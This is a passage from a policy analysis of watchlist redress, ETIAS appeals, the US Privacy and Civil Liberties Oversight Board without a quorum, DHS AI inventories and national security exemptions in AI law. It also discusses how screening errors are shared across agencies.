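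An innocent traveller would learn much more than a plotter from official notice of whether they are on the selectee list, as a calculation with invented screening rates illustrates. Suppose that staff always search people on the list and search one in twenty other travellers at random. An unlisted traveller would have a one in 8,000 chance of being searched three times in a row. After three such searches, a plotter who already thought there was a 10 per cent chance of being listed could be 99.9 per cent sure, so official confirmation would add almost nothing. An ordinary American has at most about a one in 56,000 chance of being on the list, and after the same three searches that chance would still be only about one in eight.

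The result depends on the searches being random. If other rules repeatedly single out unlisted people, a plotter can infer less from being searched, so an official answer would be more useful to him. Learning that someone is *not* listed could be especially valuable to a group choosing an attacker. Agencies can reasonably argue that "neither confirm nor deny" works only if they give everyone that answer.

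The Board also suggested that the government consider letting lawyers with security clearance read the classified evidence. Such a lawyer could spot a weak inference without revealing a source. Britain already uses cleared "special advocates" in some closed hearings, but once they have read the secret material, they generally cannot discuss the case with the person they represent. They can test the government's reasoning but may be unable to ask that person the question that would expose a factual mistake.

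The proposal would leave out most people on the list even if the government adopted it. Board member Travis LeBlanc wanted to encourage notice for citizens of certain foreign countries too. Just Security points out that DHS TRIP deals only with travel, so it can't help someone who blames the watchlist for a frozen bank account.

### Contesting a match in Europe

ETIAS, the EU's planned travel authorisation system, will give refused applicants reasons and a right to appeal in the country that refused them. The ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board, an advisory body, issued guidance on these appeals in late 2025. The guidance calls for clear reasons, access to the file and openness about any use of profiling, according to *Protecting Applicants’ Rights Ahead of ETIAS Launch* (Riehle, 2025).

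Karaiskou and Vavoula argue in *Extrajudicial and Judicial Remedies in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* that the remedies look complete in law but are inadequate in practice. Applicants will be outside the EU, often without a lawyer who knows its law. Their files may combine data from several countries and agencies, which makes a decision hard to trace.

An applicant whom the system confuses with a wanted man can contest the match with a birth certificate or fingerprints. If the system has identified the right person but the record is wrong, the error is harder to contest, especially when several countries hold records. In that case, one country decides the application after consulting the others, and it must refuse if any of them objects. The applicant appeals in the deciding country, although the disputed evidence may be in another.

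Profiling is even harder to challenge because the facts about the applicant may all be correct. A 28-year-old engineer flagged for his age and occupation, for example, would have to show that the rule linking them to risk is a bad one, which requires data on other applicants that only the authorities hold. ETIAS requires officials to assess each such case individually and forbids them to refuse an application automatically because it matched a risk rule. The applicant's best argument may therefore be that the official had no reason beyond the match, but he needs the file to make that argument.

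### The Oversight Board without a quorum

The Board published its watchlist report on 23 January 2025. According to The Record, the White House had given LeBlanc and two colleagues until that day to resign or face dismissal. President Trump removed all three, leaving Williams as the only member of a five-seat board. With fewer than three members, the Board cannot start new inquiries or finalise policy recommendations. A federal judge ruled in May 2025 that two of the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court suspended the ruling that summer.

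The Board's staff have continued to publish. In September 2025 they found that intelligence agencies had properly implemented the privacy safeguards that underpin EU–US data transfers (MLex, *PCLOB staff finds US implemented proper intelligence policies*, 2025). In April 2026 they largely praised Section 702, the law that lets American agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad without a warrant. They also warned that the FBI might miss threats because it is reluctant to search this material for Americans' data.

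Critics quoted in Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) dismissed the April report as the work of one member who favours the intelligence agencies. The Board replied that its staff work is professional and follows rules that a full quorum adopted in October 2024. The staff's concern was legitimate, since these FBI searches had fallen from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025. However, Williams is now the only member, so nobody else on the Board could write a dissent. Members had earlier disagreed publicly about watchlist notice, which Williams opposed, and readers could compare their arguments.

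### What the public can learn about the systems

US law requires federal agencies to list their uses of AI and publish the list where practicable. The Department of Homeland Security's inventory covers TSA and the border agency CBP, so it should help outsiders understand passenger screening. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* counts 238 uses. The department rated 55 of them high-impact, which means they need testing, monitoring and a way to appeal. It presumed another 49 were high-impact but later decided they were not.

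A use of AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. The department often avoids this label by pointing out that a person reviews the output. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) calls this defence a fallacy, and the experiments on automation bias support her. A department that relies on human review to avoid the high-impact label should first measure how often reviewers catch the system's errors.

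The Department of Homeland Security revised its AI inventory in the summer of 2026. CBP downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without explanation and deleted the safeguards it had previously reported, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). TSA raised a screening tool called Answer Engine to high-impact, but marked the appeal process "not applicable".

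In February GAO found that DHS's AI inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). In October Levinson-Waldman and Stafford concluded in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that the department had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. A complete filing can still be uninformative. For example, DHS stated that it had "sufficient monitoring protocols" for Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration agents use to identify people by face or fingerprint, but gave no results.

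The same entry does reveal a shared component. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses the app, but CBP runs the matching systems behind it, and ICE states that it does not test or evaluate them. An overseer who read this would know to ask CBP for the error rates. Overseers don't get such leads when agencies leave systems out of the public inventory. Lawfare reports that ICE had about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the inventory listed 23.

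A Homeland Security directive that took effect in September 2026 bars improper large-scale surveillance and predictions of people's future behaviour, but the department's chief AI officer can waive any of its requirements, including these bans. In *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026), Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology says a waiver needs no independent review, public notice or expiry date. Waivers must still comply with the law and government-wide policy. The directive also instructs the department to share its models across government and publish code. Outsiders could inspect more of its software, but more agencies would also depend on the same models.

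Even less is public about intelligence agencies. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published by the campaign group Privacy International in November 2026, found that British agencies appear to use AI to map relationships, predict movements and identify targets, with few safeguards. The group had to infer much of this from leaks, procurement notices and official statements, so its findings are better evidence of secrecy than of how well the systems work. Secrecy doesn't rule out outside scrutiny, because Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner can inspect classified files.

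### National security exemptions

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a company operates them. It does cover police and border systems, even when officers use them against terrorism. If an intelligence service shares a tool with the police, the Act covers the police's use of it.

Many of these police and border tools count as high-risk, so they will need risk management, activity logs and human oversight. These requirements were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for such tools, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The original Act gave AI components of the EU's large migration databases, including ETIAS, until the end of 2030 to comply. If ETIAS starts on schedule, its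 first three-year authorisations will expire before that deadline.

The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, excludes national defence. It also lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security interests, provided those activities respect international law. People can therefore still bring claims under the European Convention on Human Rights, but usually only after they learn that something happened to them.

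In the United States, the White House memorandum that defines high-impact AI exempts national security systems. The Biden administration wrote a separate framework for national security systems in October 2024. It banned some uses and required testing and human oversight for others, such as labelling someone a known or suspected terrorist. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the framework and told officials to review the policies made under that order. Congress did not write the framework, so a president can change or withdraw it without a vote in Congress.

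### Errors across agencies

Redress can remove a false entry from a shared list, which helps the person at every agency that uses the list, but it finds few of the errors. If one in ten of the roughly 6,000 US persons on the watchlist did not belong there, the 88 removals in 22 months would account for at most 15 per cent of the unjustified entries. Complaints also reveal almost nothing about threats that the system missed.

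Outside pressure does more to reduce systemic risk when it changes a rule or a tool. The US government began telling Americans about their no-fly status after a court found the old procedure unconstitutional, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Mislabeled as a Threat*. Karaiskou and Vavoula cite a British algorithm that sorted visa applications by risk, which the government withdrew after campaigners sued over discrimination. The withdrawal spared every later applicant the same error. These cases show that outsiders can fix a shared fault, but they don't show how many such faults outsiders miss.

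Oversight can also push agencies towards more false positives, because missed attackers lead to public inquiries and even large numbers of needless searches seldom do. The Washington Post reported in December 2010 that officials had changed the rules after the failed airliner bombing of Christmas 2009 so that a single credible tip could put someone on the watchlist.

Few overseers can look for errors that several agencies share. An inspector general normally covers one department. A House bill reproduced by Bill Sponsor would require annual audits only of Homeland Security's watchlist nominations of US persons. The council that sets watchlisting standards spans the agencies, but two of the organisations that run the system chair it. GAO came closest in 2025, when it examined the procedures and deadlines of eight agencies, but it did not measure how often they made the same mistake. The Oversight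 Board could also look across agencies if it had enough members to open an inquiry.

An overseer with that access could first check whether every agency had deleted its copies of the entries for the 88 people the center removed.
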